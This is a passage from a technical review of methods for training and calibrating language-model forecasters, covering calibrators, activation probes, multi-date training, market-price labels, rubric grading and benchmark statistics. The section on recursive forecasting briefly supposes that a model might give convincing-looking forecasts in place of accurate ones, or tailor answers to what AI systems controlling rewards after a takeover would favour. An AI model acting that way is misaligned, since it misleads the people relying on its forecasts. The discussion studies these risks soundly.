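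Some of the improvement from training was also specific to the subject. Igoe and colleagues trained another version, which outputs a number instead of text, on two of the domains and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in Murphy's reliability term but almost none of the improvement in resolution. All three domains had the same base rate by design, which probably helped the calibration carry over.

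### A calibrator that reads the question

A correction can do more than Platt scaling if it uses more than the stated probability. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Beta-Bernoulli calibrator in which a second, small language model takes the question and the first model's forecast as input. The first model stays unchanged and can be a commercial one with private weights.

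The small model, Llama-3.2-1B, has 1 billion parameters. An added output layer converts the model's representation of the text into a distribution over probabilities, which combines five beta distributions. A beta distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its mean is α ÷ (α + β), so Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, but the second is much narrower. The mean of the combined curve is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain the forecast is.

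One version learns from outcomes only. Its training maximizes the log score of the mean, so the data don't determine the distribution's width. For example, Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 0.6, so they get the same score whatever happens. The other version also learns to match the spread of human forecasts on each question. Metaculus provides individual forecasts, but Polymarket provides only a price, so Dai and colleagues use the range of prices from the market's opening to its close. This measures how much the price moved rather than how much people disagreed, and it includes late prices, which may already reflect the answer.

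They trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025, drawn from the two sites, and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. For comparison, they tested two models that other groups had trained to forecast: OpenForecaster-8B, which Chandak and colleagues built from Qwen3-8B, and the *Future-as-Label* model, built from Qwen3-32B.

| Forecaster | 8B: Brier score | AUC-ROC | 32B: Brier score | AUC-ROC |
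|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3, one answer | 0.185 | 0.633 | 0.158 | 0.661 |
| Original, average of ten answers | 0.169 | 0.661 | 0.143 | 0.700 |
| Original, isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.638 | 0.137 | 0.662 |
| Original, calibrator from outcomes | 0.138 | 0.662 | 0.135 | 0.684 |
| Original, calibrator with human forecasts | 0.137 | 0.673 | 0.133 | 0.686 |
| Trained to forecast | 0.157 | 0.663 | 0.137 | 0.677 |
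| Trained, isotonic regression | 0.139 | 0.665 | 0.134 | 0.677 |
| Trained, calibrator with human forecasts | 0.136 | 0.690 | 0.132 | 0.694 |

The calibrated original models beat both trained forecasters, and Dai and colleagues suggest that a small calibrator can be a more efficient alternative to fine-tuning. Human forecasts improved the Brier score by only about as much as it varied between training runs.

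The comparison uses matching base models but different training data. The calibrator was trained on data from the same two sites that supplied the test questions. OpenForecaster-8B was trained mainly on free-form questions, and the *Future-as-Label* model on questions generated from news. The models also receive no news articles in the test and are instructed to recall relevant facts instead. Both trained forecasters were trained on questions that came with articles, so the test leaves out much of what they learned to use.

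The base rate matters even more. Since 83% of the test questions resolved no, answering 17% to every question would score 0.141. OpenForecaster-8B does worse, and the best result in the table is only 0.009 better. Much of the apparent gain from correction therefore comes from learning that most of these events do not happen. After isotonic regression is applied to both the original and the trained models, training improves the score by 0.002 for the smaller model and 0.003 for the larger.

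Dai and colleagues also include Platt scaling, but their version multiplies the probability instead of its log-odds. That formula changes forecasts even when they are already well calibrated, which may be why it raised the *Future-as-Label* model's ECE from 0.046 to 0.061.

The calibrator is a trained forecaster. When Dai and colleagues withheld the first forecast and gave the calibrator only the question, it still reached an AUC-ROC of 0.650, higher than Qwen3-8B's 0.633. So its better ranking comes partly from what it learned about which kinds of question resolve yes. The method leaves the large model unchanged, but it replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training of a smaller model rather than with a formula.

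This extra knowledge helped on a third site. On 3,208 Kalshi questions, isotonic regression fitted to the other two sites raised Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.244, while the calibrator lowered it to 0.228. The *Future-as-Label* model scored 0.258 there, worse than the model it was trained from.

### Reading the model's activations

Another source of information is the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. Without changing the model, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer would turn out to be right.

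The main model tested was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis had trained with reinforcement learning to forecast. It answered free-form questions from OpenForesight. The chosen probe reads layer 21 of 36, over the prompt and the reasoning but not the final answer. On 302 test questions with ten rollouts each, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Most of the difference came from high forecasts. Answers that the model gave a probability of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those it gave about 75% were right 44% of the time.

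The probe ranked the answers no better than the stated probabilities did, with an AUC-ROC of 0.756 against 0.758. On this model, the probe improved calibration but gave no evidence of additional knowledge, so Platt scaling might have done as well. Sarfati and colleagues did not test a corrected version of the stated probabilities on forecasting questions. On mathematics problems, correcting them with isotonic regression gave a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe ranked the answers better.

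Probes did help with two general models. For GLM-4.5-Air, a probe raised the AUC-ROC from 0.691 to 0.783 and cut the ECE from 0.255 to 0.102. The ranking still improved after the researchers removed rollouts whose reasoning already contained a probability. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.054, but a similar check left the gain in ranking uncertain. GLM-4.5-Air's activations evidently held information about its answers that its stated probability did not reflect and that no rescaling of that probability could recover. Training a model to forecast may teach it to include this information in its stated probability. That would explain why the probe found nothing extra in Eternis-Forecaster, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure.

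Activations also reveal influences on a forecast that the written reasoning omits. Removing one news article moved the Eternis model's forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those, the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The output of a probe on the model's activations still shifted in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these 107 cases.

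### Averaging several answers

Averaging a model's answers to the same question can improve its forecasts without using any outcomes. For any set of forecasts on one question, the Brier score of their average equals the average of their Brier scores minus their variance. If a model's answers typically differ from their average by ten percentage points, averaging many of them improves the score by about 0.01. Averaging does not remove errors that all the answers share.

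In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used the median of seven forecasts from untrained Qwen3-32B as a control for training. It improved the Brier score by only 0.008 on Metaculus questions and worsened it by 0.005 on generated ones, far short of what training achieved. Calibration got slightly worse on both tests. Taking the median doesn't remove a bias towards yes that all of a model's answers share.

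Averaging helped the same base model more in Dai and colleagues' test. Averaging ten answers lowered its Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143 and raised its AUC-ROC from 0.661 to 0.700, higher than that of either the calibrator or the trained model. Using the mean instead of the median probably doesn't explain the difference, because *AIA Forecaster* found the two about equally good. The model had no news articles in this test, so its answers may have varied more, leaving more noise for averaging to remove. Xu and colleagues note that repeated sampling often adds little diversity and that changing the input can work better.

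Averaging reduces noise and Platt scaling corrects systematic error, so they can be used together, as in *AIA Forecaster*. Generating ten answers takes ten times the computation on every question, whereas training is done only once.

### When to correct and when to train

Correcting the probabilities is enough when the model already ranks events about as well as its evidence allows and future questions resemble past ones. It also works without access to the model's weights, which training requires. Platt scaling is worth trying before training if a few hundred resolved questions are available, and it needs to be fitted again when the mix of questions changes.

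Training is worthwhile when it improves how well the model ranks events by probability, as it did in Igoe and colleagues' experiment. The evidence that training improves ranking on news questions is weaker. In the comparison of scoring rules, training GPT-OSS-120B with the log reward improved its calibration far more than its ranking.

Xu and colleagues call for comparing training and external correction with the same data, model and computing budget, since training may otherwise get credit for fixing an error that a simple formula could fix. For news forecasting, both methods should use the same base model, articles and outcomes. Researchers should then also apply Platt scaling to the trained model, fitted on questions outside its training set, and sample the same number of answers from each model. If the trained model still has a better Brier score and a higher AUC-ROC on later questions,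 it has learned something about the events that the correction could not provide.

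## Training the model to search and to forecast at several dates

In most of the studies described so far, the researchers or their software chose the news that the model read. Chandak and colleagues attached a few retrieved passages to each question, and Mantic's research agents prepared the material before training began. A model trained this way learns to judge evidence but not to find it. It also gets only one noisy yes-or-no outcome per event, often months later.

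The choice of news can limit what training achieves. Levy blamed short news summaries for the ceiling his small models reached. The essay *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* describes a follow-up in which the model had tools that resemble the live internet but return only old material, such as saved web pages and past versions of Wikipedia articles. The compute needed for training grows with the square of a transcript's length, so long searches require a lot of it. But a model trained with as few as three tool calls per question could make good use of ten when tested.

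### Replaying past events

AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues' training method, has the model search a single news archive. It runs in an environment that Ye, Wang and colleagues built from 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated articles (*Forecast-Dojo*, 2026). The archive mostly relies on publishers' dates, so it doesn't fully protect against the late edits described earlier.

Each event has between three and ten forecast dates, roughly the square root of its number of usable days, so that long-running events don't dominate the data. An event with 49 usable days gets seven dates. The researchers spread the dates over the event's life, favoured days when the market moved or a lot of news appeared, and left out the last two days.

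They also dropped events whose actual outcome the market had considered nearly certain. Because this filter depends on the outcome, an event that the market got badly wrong can stay in the set, while a similar one that went as expected is dropped. Surprises may therefore be slightly too common in the data, which would teach a model to hedge.

Forecasting the same event at different dates gives the model different problems. Ye, Wang and colleagues tested twelve untrained models on 230 later events. With search tools, the models' average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the final third. Without tools, it stayed near 0.769. These scores use the summed scale, which runs up to 2. The forecasts barely improved between dates with little new evidence, but improved by 0.071 between dates with the most new evidence.

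### How AlphaBet trains

At each date, the model receives the question and its rules. It can search articles published up to that date, read them in full and run calculations in Python. It then gives a probability for every possible answer. Training uses GRPO with a Brier reward and no standard-deviation normalisation, and compares 16 rollouts for the same event and date.

The update applies to everything the model wrote, including its search queries. If one rollout looks up a central bank's meeting calendar and produces a better forecast as a result, training makes similar searches more likely. Training compares rollouts only with others from the same date. Otherwise, a forecast made in the last week would beat one from the first month simply because more news was available.

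Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 3,965 event-date pairs drawn from 1,028 events. A 120-step run took about 62 hours on 136 high-end processors, far more computation than Levy's small runs needed.

Tasks that ask about the same event at different dates share one outcome, so the 3,965 tasks provide fewer than 3,965 independent labels. If a candidate unexpectedly wins an election, the same surprise counts against sensible forecasts at every date. If the luck in the scores had a correlation of 0.5 between any two dates, four dates for one event would average out luck only as well as 1.6 separate events. With perfect correlation, they would do no better than one event. At each date, the best expected Brier score still comes from forecasting the chance of the outcome given the news so far, so the shared outcome adds noise but no bias.

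### Finding evidence and reporting probabilities

A forecast can be poor because the model missed an important article or because it misjudged the articles it read. Ye and colleagues call these the information gap and the reporting gap. The information gap is the difference between the probability that the whole archive supports and the probability that the model's own reading supports. The reporting gap is the difference between the probability that the model's reading supports and the probability it states. Under the Brier score, each gap is an average squared difference, and their sum is the model's expected excess loss over an ideal forecaster who has read the whole archive.

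For example, suppose the model reads similar articles about two events, and the articles support a 65% chance for each. An article it missed would have raised the chance to 80% for one event and lowered it to 50% for the other. The model forecasts 90% for both. On the ordinary yes-or-no scale, the information gap is 0.15² = 0.0225 and the reporting gap is 0.25² = 0.0625. Their sum, 0.085, equals the average of (0.9 − 0.8)² and (0.9 − 0.5)².

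Because the reward depends only on the total, training can improve a model's forecasts while making its searches worse, as long as better reporting makes up for the loss.

### What several dates added

Ye and colleagues tested the models on the 230 later events in Forecast-Dojo and on 343 questions from FutureX, a benchmark of upcoming events. Every row of the table except the first uses GLM-4.5-Air. In the BLF method, an untrained model keeps an explicit statement of its beliefs and updates it regularly.

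| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo: Brier score | Accuracy | FutureX: Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 | 30.6% |
| Untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| Untrained, with BLF | 0.671 | 45.8% | 0.592 | 51.1% |
| OpenForecaster recipe | 0.765 | 42.8% | 0.583 | 52.6% |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
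| AlphaBet, several dates | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
| AlphaBet, several dates with notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% | 0.545 | 55.2% |

Training on one date per event produced about 60% of the improvement on Forecast-Dojo, and using several dates produced the rest. The benefit of using several dates was largest for early forecasts, at 0.072 when the event was more than 14 days from closing, compared with 0.017 in the last three days. BLF scored almost as well as the model trained on one date per event, but BLF's score averages four attempts, while the AlphaBet scores are for single attempts.

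Both training runs used the same events and the same number of rollouts per step, so the single-date run repeated each task almost four times as often. This repetition may explain part of its disadvantage, so the comparison doesn't show that the multi-date run did better because it learned from changing news. A run on 3,965 separate events would show how much an extra date helps compared with a new event.

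The model used the notebook to record its current beliefs, evidence and open questions, and received these notes at the next date. This made each training step take 2.3 times as long and gave slightly worse results. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model got no reward for notes that helped a later forecast, because the program scored each date separately. Among the twelve untrained models in the *Forecast-Dojo* test, a notebook improved the Brier score of six and worsened that of the other six. It cut the cost per forecast by a median of 24% for the five commercial models.

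### Swapping the evidence

To find out which gap had shrunk, Ye and colleagues saved the search results and articles that the untrained and trained models had collected for each test question. They removed the models' queries, reasoning and forecasts, then gave each collection to four models that could not search, including two that had not been used in the training.

| Model reading the evidence | No evidence | Collected by the untrained model | Collected by the trained model |
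|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model forecast better with the evidence the trained model found, by 0.011 to 0.016. This included the two outside models, so the trained model had not merely learned to find articles that suited its own way of reading. With the same evidence, the trained GLM beat the untrained one by 0.058 to 0.060. Better forecasting from the same evidence therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement in this test.

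Much of the improvement did not depend on the news. Without any articles, the trained model still led by 0.035, which suggests that it had learned more sensible starting probabilities. Platt scaling might have provided some of this improvement without training the model, but the experiment did not include it.

The total improvement in the swap test was 0.074, less than the 0.105 in the main test. The difference may be partly due to scoring, because the main test gave unusable forecasts the worst possible score, while the swap test replaced them with equal probabilities.

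### When training reduces searching

The OpenForecaster row in the main table is for a model that trained on prepared passages and then had to search for itself in the test. Ye and colleagues made it by applying the recipe of Chandak and colleagues to GLM-4.5-Air, with 52,183 new free-form questions. It made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its accuracy rose slightly on Forecast-Dojo, but its Brier score got worse.

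Less searching is a plausible cause, but the format of the answers may also have contributed. The OpenForecaster model names one answer and a probability, and the test divides the remaining probability equally among the other answers. Suppose two of eight candidates have chances of 50% and 40%, and the other six share the remaining 10%. Even if the model correctly gives the favourite 50%, the equal division gives the runner-up only 7%. That division raises the expected Brier score by about 0.13, more than the 0.034 by which the model trailed its untrained version. On FutureX, where the model could answer in each question's own format, the same recipe improved the score.

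A model can also learn to search by imitation. Ye, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on the research transcripts of a much larger Qwen3 model. The smaller model's tool calls rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per forecast, and its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749. Giving every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.771, so most of the improvement only brought the model level with uninformed guessing.

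### Scoring a forecast against the next one

Replaying past events removes the wait for outcomes only for events that have already resolved. A model released six months ago cannot train on a two-year forecast made after its release, because no outcome exists yet. One possible solution is to base the reward on something that becomes available before the outcome.

Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal that Redwood Research published in April 2026, uses the model's own next forecast. The example is an election on November 7. On August 7, the model predicts the forecast it will make on September 7, which in turn predicts its forecast of October 7. The October forecast is about the election itself. With invented probabilities for a candidate who wins, the rewards would be as follows:

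| Forecast made on | Probability | Compared with | Squared error | Reward arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | 55% | 60%, the September forecast | 0.0025 | September 7 |
| September 7 | 60% | 72%, the October forecast | 0.0144 | October 7 |
| October 7 | 72% | 100%, the outcome | 0.0784 | November 7 |

The incentive argument works backwards from the election. In October, the model does best by forecasting the true chance of a win. In September, it should therefore predict the average of the honest forecasts it might make in October, which equals the chance of a win as seen in September. The same reasoning applies in August. If the model can predict a mistake in its later forecast, training gives it an incentive to avoid that mistake when it makes the later forecast, provided it can also recognize the mistake then.

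The intermediate rewards are also less noisy. Suppose that in September the October forecast is equally likely to be 72% or 48%. Both are 12 points from the 60% average, so the October forecast has a variance of 0.0144. The election result has a variance of 0.24, almost 17 times as much.

Arun mainly wants to get honest answers from a capable model that optimizes only for rewards that arrive soon after it answers. If training has rewarded long-range forecasts for how convincing they look, such a model may write polished arguments instead of giving its most accurate forecasts. Explaining the new reward to the model might improve its forecasts even before further training. No experiments have tested the proposal. As a training method, it closely resembles temporal difference learning, an established technique that moves each estimate part of the way towards the next one.

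Errors can build up along the chain. Suppose the model is biased toward optimistic answers, so that it maximizes its Brier reward plus 0.1 times the probability it states. It then does best by answering five percentage points above its actual expectation. The October forecast is five points too high, the September forecast ten, and the August forecast 15. Under the log score, Arun expects such a bias to grow exponentially. Training should reduce these errors, but only the October forecast is scored against the real outcome, so the correction has to pass back through the chain to the earlier forecasts.

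The proposal has other weaknesses:

- Without a real outcome at the end, the model could answer 50% every time and match its later forecasts perfectly.
- If other AI systems might control the rewards by the end, the model has a reason to predict what they would reward. The method therefore suits events that resolve well before any such takeover.
- The final measurement can be wrong or open to tampering. A model asked which safety test works best might name the one that will score highest on a flawed benchmark.
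- A published forecast can make itself come true, for example by persuading AI companies that their rivals will speed up. This problem affects forecasting in general.
- The forecasts become less reliable if developers train another system to produce favourable ones.
- The model has to believe that the promised rewards will come.

A model can also revisit an open question without changing its weights. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes Milkyway, an agent that compares its successive forecasts with new evidence to identify what it missed, then edits its written guidance for the next attempt. This provides feedback before the outcome is known, but news can mislead. If a ceasefire looks likely for a week and then falls through, an earlier low forecast was not necessarily a mistake.

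### Market prices and later forecasts as labels

Training on a market price doesn't require waiting for the outcome or another forecast. Levy concludes that training on true probabilities would be orders of magnitude faster than training on outcomes, but a market price only approximates the true probability.

Whether market prices or outcomes are the better training labels depends on how many similar events are available. Suppose each event of some kind has a 70% chance of happening, but the market consistently prices it at 75%. A model that learns from prices keeps a squared error of 0.0025 however many examples it sees. A model that estimates the chance from n independent outcomes has an average squared error of 0.21/n, which is below 0.0025 once n exceeds 84. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a small simulation, where outcomes became the better label after fewer events when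 market errors were larger.

A training label can combine the market price and the outcome. If the label is halfway between the two, the five-point price error shrinks to 2.5 points and the variance of the noise falls to a quarter of its level for outcomes alone. Lee and colleagues suggest adding a term to the reward that keeps forecasts close to the market price, with less weight when few people have traded. They also consider showing the model the price as evidence. The model can then still learn from outcomes when to disagree with the market.

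Training on a later market price only works for events that have a market. For other events, Lee and colleagues propose training the model on its own later forecast, made with newer information. This resembles Arun's proposal, but they would extend it to questions that never get a clear outcome, such as whether ChatGPT improved the teaching of English. For those questions, nothing would correct a bias that the earlier and later forecasts share, such as giving too much weight to dramatic news.

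Lee and colleagues also propose rewarding the model for answering related questions that resolve sooner. A model forecasting an election could forecast who will lead the polls in October. These questions have real outcomes, so a proper score still rewards honest probabilities, but skill at predicting polls may not carry over to predicting the winner. The researchers would let a language model write some of the questions after the election, choosing events that turned out to matter. The choice of events could reveal the result, much as questions written from later news articles do.

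### Grading the research itself

Training can also reward the quality of the research. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, the model divides its work into segments. After each one, it summarizes its beliefs and evidence, clears the raw search results and continues from the summary. A separate model, GLM-5.2, grades each segment on searching, treatment of evidence, reasoning, probabilities and the accuracy of the summary, without access to the outcome. Serious faults, such as invented facts, receive −1 instead.

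In a check of 150 attempts at 30 open Polymarket questions, attempts with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. The outcome was therefore a poor measure of how well the model had worked, which is the reason for grading the process. The table gives Brier scores on the ordinary yes-or-no scale for a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters.

| Stage of training | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket, 126 questions |
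|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| After imitating example transcripts | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Then trained on grades with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Then trained on grades with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |

Nearly all of the improvement on ForecastBench came from training on the grades, while most of the improvement on Polymarket came earlier, when the model imitated the transcripts and began using summaries. The Polymarket questions covered only six days, so the small differences there could easily be due to chance.

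The grades arrive immediately and remove the luck of the outcome. The paper proves that they also leave the average update unchanged, but only if each grade equals the average final reward that segment would lead to. The grading doesn't guarantee this, because it is based on whether a probability has a defensible basis. A well-argued 80% can get a good grade even when such events happen 60% of the time. Rewards based on outcomes would expose that error over repeated cases, but a model trained on grades alone could keep making it for as long as its arguments earned good grades.

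## Judging the result against other models, markets and people

Most of these studies report how much better a model forecasts after training than before. An improvement shows that training had an effect, but a model that started out poor may still be of little use. A claim of progress should also hold up when the model is compared with a constant forecast, a larger model without forecasting training, the market price at the time of the forecast, and skilled people.

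### From a constant forecast to a market price

Giving every question the same probability, based on how often past questions resolved yes, requires no model or news. Of the questions Turtel and colleagues used to compare scoring rules, 28.5% resolved yes, so a constant forecast of 28.5% has a Brier score of 0.204. Untrained GPT-OSS-120B reduced that error by 9%, and the Brier-trained version reduced it by 19%. Comparing them with a constant 50% forecast would overstate these reductions as 26% and 34%.

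Always answering 18.8% scored 22.3 points on Mantic's test, which implies that about 23% of the questions resolved yes. Knowing the exact rate would have added only about half a point. A forecaster could therefore have earned nearly half of the trained model's 45.8 points without reading anything. The gain from training also looks proportionally larger when measured against this constant answer, since the model's margin over it grew from 16.3 points to 23.5.

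A trained model can beat a larger untrained one without being a good forecaster, because the larger model may be weak. In *Future-as-Label*, the smaller trained model beat an untrained Qwen3-235B, which had a Brier score of 0.211 on Metaculus questions. If 30% of those questions resolved yes, forecasting 30% for every question would have scored 0.210. The comparison does show that training can make up for size.

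A market price is harder to beat, because traders read the news too and can profit by correcting a wrong price. Ye and colleagues compared GLM-4.5-Air's log scores with the crowd's on the same dates. The model scored 0.73 below the crowd on average before training and 0.40 below after it. This means the untrained model typically gave the actual outcome about half the probability the crowd did, and the trained model about two-thirds.

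Skilled forecasters are the hardest comparison to arrange, because researchers have to recruit them before anyone knows the outcomes. The training studies compare their models with crowds and markets instead, so the evidence about skilled forecasters comes from public tournaments.

### The studies side by side

Scores in the table are Brier scores, where lower is better, unless it states otherwise.

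| Study | Model | Training data | Reward or method | Test | Before → after | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | GPT-4, in a larger system | 6,000 selected forecasts | Imitation | Questions from forecasting sites | 0.186 → 0.179 | Crowd: 0.149 |
| *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 9,427 Polymarket questions | DPO | 2,300 Polymarket questions | 0.212 → 0.197 | GPT-4o: 0.196 |
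| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 10,000 Polymarket and 100,000 generated questions | Brier | 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 → 0.190 (seven forecasts combined) | o1: 0.202; market: 0.151 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 52,183 free-form and 2,000 yes-or-no questions | Accuracy plus Brier | 302 free-form questions | Improved, on a different scale | Better than GPT-OSS-120B |
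| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated questions | Log | 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 → 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| Same | Same | Same | Same | 500 generated questions | 0.243 → 0.198 | Qwen3-235B: 0.226 |
| Thinking Machines, with Mantic | GPT-OSS-120B | About 10,000 generated questions | Brier | Metaculus tournament, Q2 2025 | 38.6 → 45.8 points (higher is better) | Constant: 22.3 |
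| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | GPT-OSS-120B | 7,076 generated questions | Brier (one of five) | 965 generated questions | 0.186 → 0.165 | Constant: 0.204 |
| *Forecasting with RL* | GLM-5.3 | 1,024 market questions | Brier | 256 market questions | 0.205 → 0.153 | Constant: 0.229 |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 Polymarket events | Brier | 230 Polymarket events | 0.731 → 0.626 (summed scale) | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |

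Scores depend heavily on the questions, so the forecaster with the lowest score in the table is not necessarily the best. Untrained Qwen3-32B scored 0.247 and 0.243 on the two tests in *Future-as-Label*, but 0.158 on the market questions that Dai and colleagues used to test their calibrator. It had news articles in the first two tests but not in the third, where it scored better mainly because 83% of the questions resolved no.

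Adjusting for the base rate does not solve the problem either, because two sets of questions can both resolve yes half the time and still differ in difficulty. The best possible Brier score is 0.25 on a set of coin tosses and close to 0 on a set of questions whose answers are nearly certain from the news. Results also depend on how far ahead the model forecasts, what it may read, and how many answers the researchers combine. Xu and colleagues decided against ranking systems across papers for a related reason. They cite an audit of twelve benchmark papers, which found that some omitted details of the software around the model and that none of the eight papers on agents reported the cost of running them.

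### How many questions a comparison needs

Even on a single test, a score depends partly on luck. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, the Brier scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 0.2. The average over 300 questions therefore has a standard error of 0.2 ÷ √300, or about 0.012, so 95% of the time it will be within about 0.023 of the average over an unlimited number of similar questions. Many of the score differences in this field are smaller than that.

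Comparing two models on the same questions helps, because much of the luck affects both. A paired comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's, question by question, and most of the shared luck cancels. If the two models' scores have a correlation of ρ and each has a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the average difference over n questions is

s × √(2(1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Turtel and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to compare scoring rules. They drew 2,000 samples of test questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference between the models each time. Their confidence interval implies a standard error of 0.005 for the gain from Brier training. With a standard deviation of 0.2, that implies a correlation of about 0.7. The table uses these values to show how large a difference must be to reach two standard errors.

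| Test questions | Standard error of one average | Difference needed, unpaired | Difference needed, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| 300 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| 2,300 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports a significant difference between its trained model and o1 on a paired test, even though o1's score of 0.202 falls within the 95% interval for the trained model's score of 0.190 (0.178 to 0.203). The earlier study of DPO did not pair its scores, so its p-values of 0.015 to 0.018 for three of its four comparisons with untrained and control models probably understate the evidence of a difference.

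Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. Ye and colleagues made 797 forecasts about only 230 events, so they resampled whole events instead of single forecasts. The resulting interval for their trained model runs from 0.574 to 0.677. Resampling questions also doesn't capture variation between training runs, which researchers can measure only by repeating the training.

### Betting against Polymarket

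*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* contains the most detailed comparison with a market. The researchers compared the trained model's forecasts on 1,265 test questions with the Polymarket prices at the time of each forecast. The prices scored 0.151 and the model 0.190, a difference far too large to be luck. Traders had a small advantage because they could react to news from the day of the forecast, which the model's search missed because it worked in whole days.

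The researchers then simulated bets. A "yes" share on Polymarket pays $1 if the event happens, and a "no" share pays $1 if it does not. The simulation bought one "yes" share when the model's probability was above the "yes" price and one "no" share when it was below. It added one cent to each price for fees and slippage (the gap between the quoted price and the price a buyer gets). The bets cost $433 in total and made a $52 profit, a 12% return. The same procedure earned $39 with o1's forecasts.

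A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still make money this way, because each bet depends only on which side of the price its forecast falls. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, the market's forecast is 50% and the model's is 80%. The model's squared error against the true chance is 0.04, and the market's is only 0.01. But the model's forecast still leads to buying a "yes" share, which costs 51 cents with the added cent and is worth 60 cents on average. Averaging the two forecasts gives 65%, which is closer to the truth than either, so a model can add information to the market's forecast even when it is less accurate.

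Nearly all of the profit came from questions with a market price between 40% and 60%. Bets on these questions won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied, with an interval of 8.0 to 15.7, and returned about 20%. Where the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance. The width of the interval suggests that about 650 questions, half of the test set, had prices near 50%. The researchers excluded only questions with no trading volume, so some of these markets may have had very few trades by the forecast date. Their prices would then reflect a lack of traders rather than a considered opinion.

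If the bets were independent, the standard deviation of the total profit would be at most about $18. A profit of $52 is therefore unlikely to be luck alone, although luck would matter more if some bets were on related questions. The $13 lead over o1 is much less certain.

The simulation also leaves out most of what makes trading difficult:

- It buys one share per question. A larger order would use up the cheapest offers and push up the price, especially where few people trade.
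- It charges the same cent everywhere, although the gap between buying and selling prices varies. An extra cost of just over four cents per share would have wiped out the profit.
- It ignores how long the money stays tied up, so 12% is not an annual return.
- It assumes that other traders do not react. If many people bet on the same model's forecasts, prices would adjust and the opportunity would shrink.

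The paper itself warns against reading the result as an estimate of what the model would earn in financial markets.

### OpenForecaster on new sources, distant events and exams

Chandak and colleagues ran the widest range of tests on their 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster. The main test has 302 free-form questions about events from May to August 2025. To check that the model had not just learned the habits of particular newspapers, they wrote the questions from articles by five outlets not used in training, including Al Jazeera English, Fox News and the Indian broadcaster NDTV. They began with 1,000 questions, removed those that a model with web search could not answer, and checked the rest by hand.

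On the paper's adapted Brier score, OpenForecaster beat GPT-OSS-120B, which has fifteen times as many parameters. Its accuracy was higher than Qwen3-235B's but slightly lower than the other large models'. On 86 questions from FutureX, it was the most accurate model by a wide margin and came close to the best Brier score. The FutureX results call for caution because an accuracy near 50% on 86 questions has a standard error of more than five percentage points.

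The training data also helped other models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained 25 percentage points in accuracy and overtook Qwen3-235B, and its scores kept improving as the researchers added questions. Part of this gain may reflect better general reasoning, because Llama, unlike Qwen3-8B, had no earlier reinforcement learning.

Events as far away as 2028 have no outcomes yet, so the researchers tested whether the model's forecasts were consistent with each other. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, someone could sell it a $1 bet on each side, collect $1.10 and pay out only $1 whatever happens. The arbitrage metrics are based on such guaranteed profits, and the frequentist metrics on whether the contradictions are larger than random variation would explain. Training improved the arbitrage metrics by 44% and the frequentist metrics by 19%, without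 any news articles. Consistency is a weaker test than accuracy, because a model that answers 50% to both a question and its opposite is perfectly consistent. But Chandak and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between the two.

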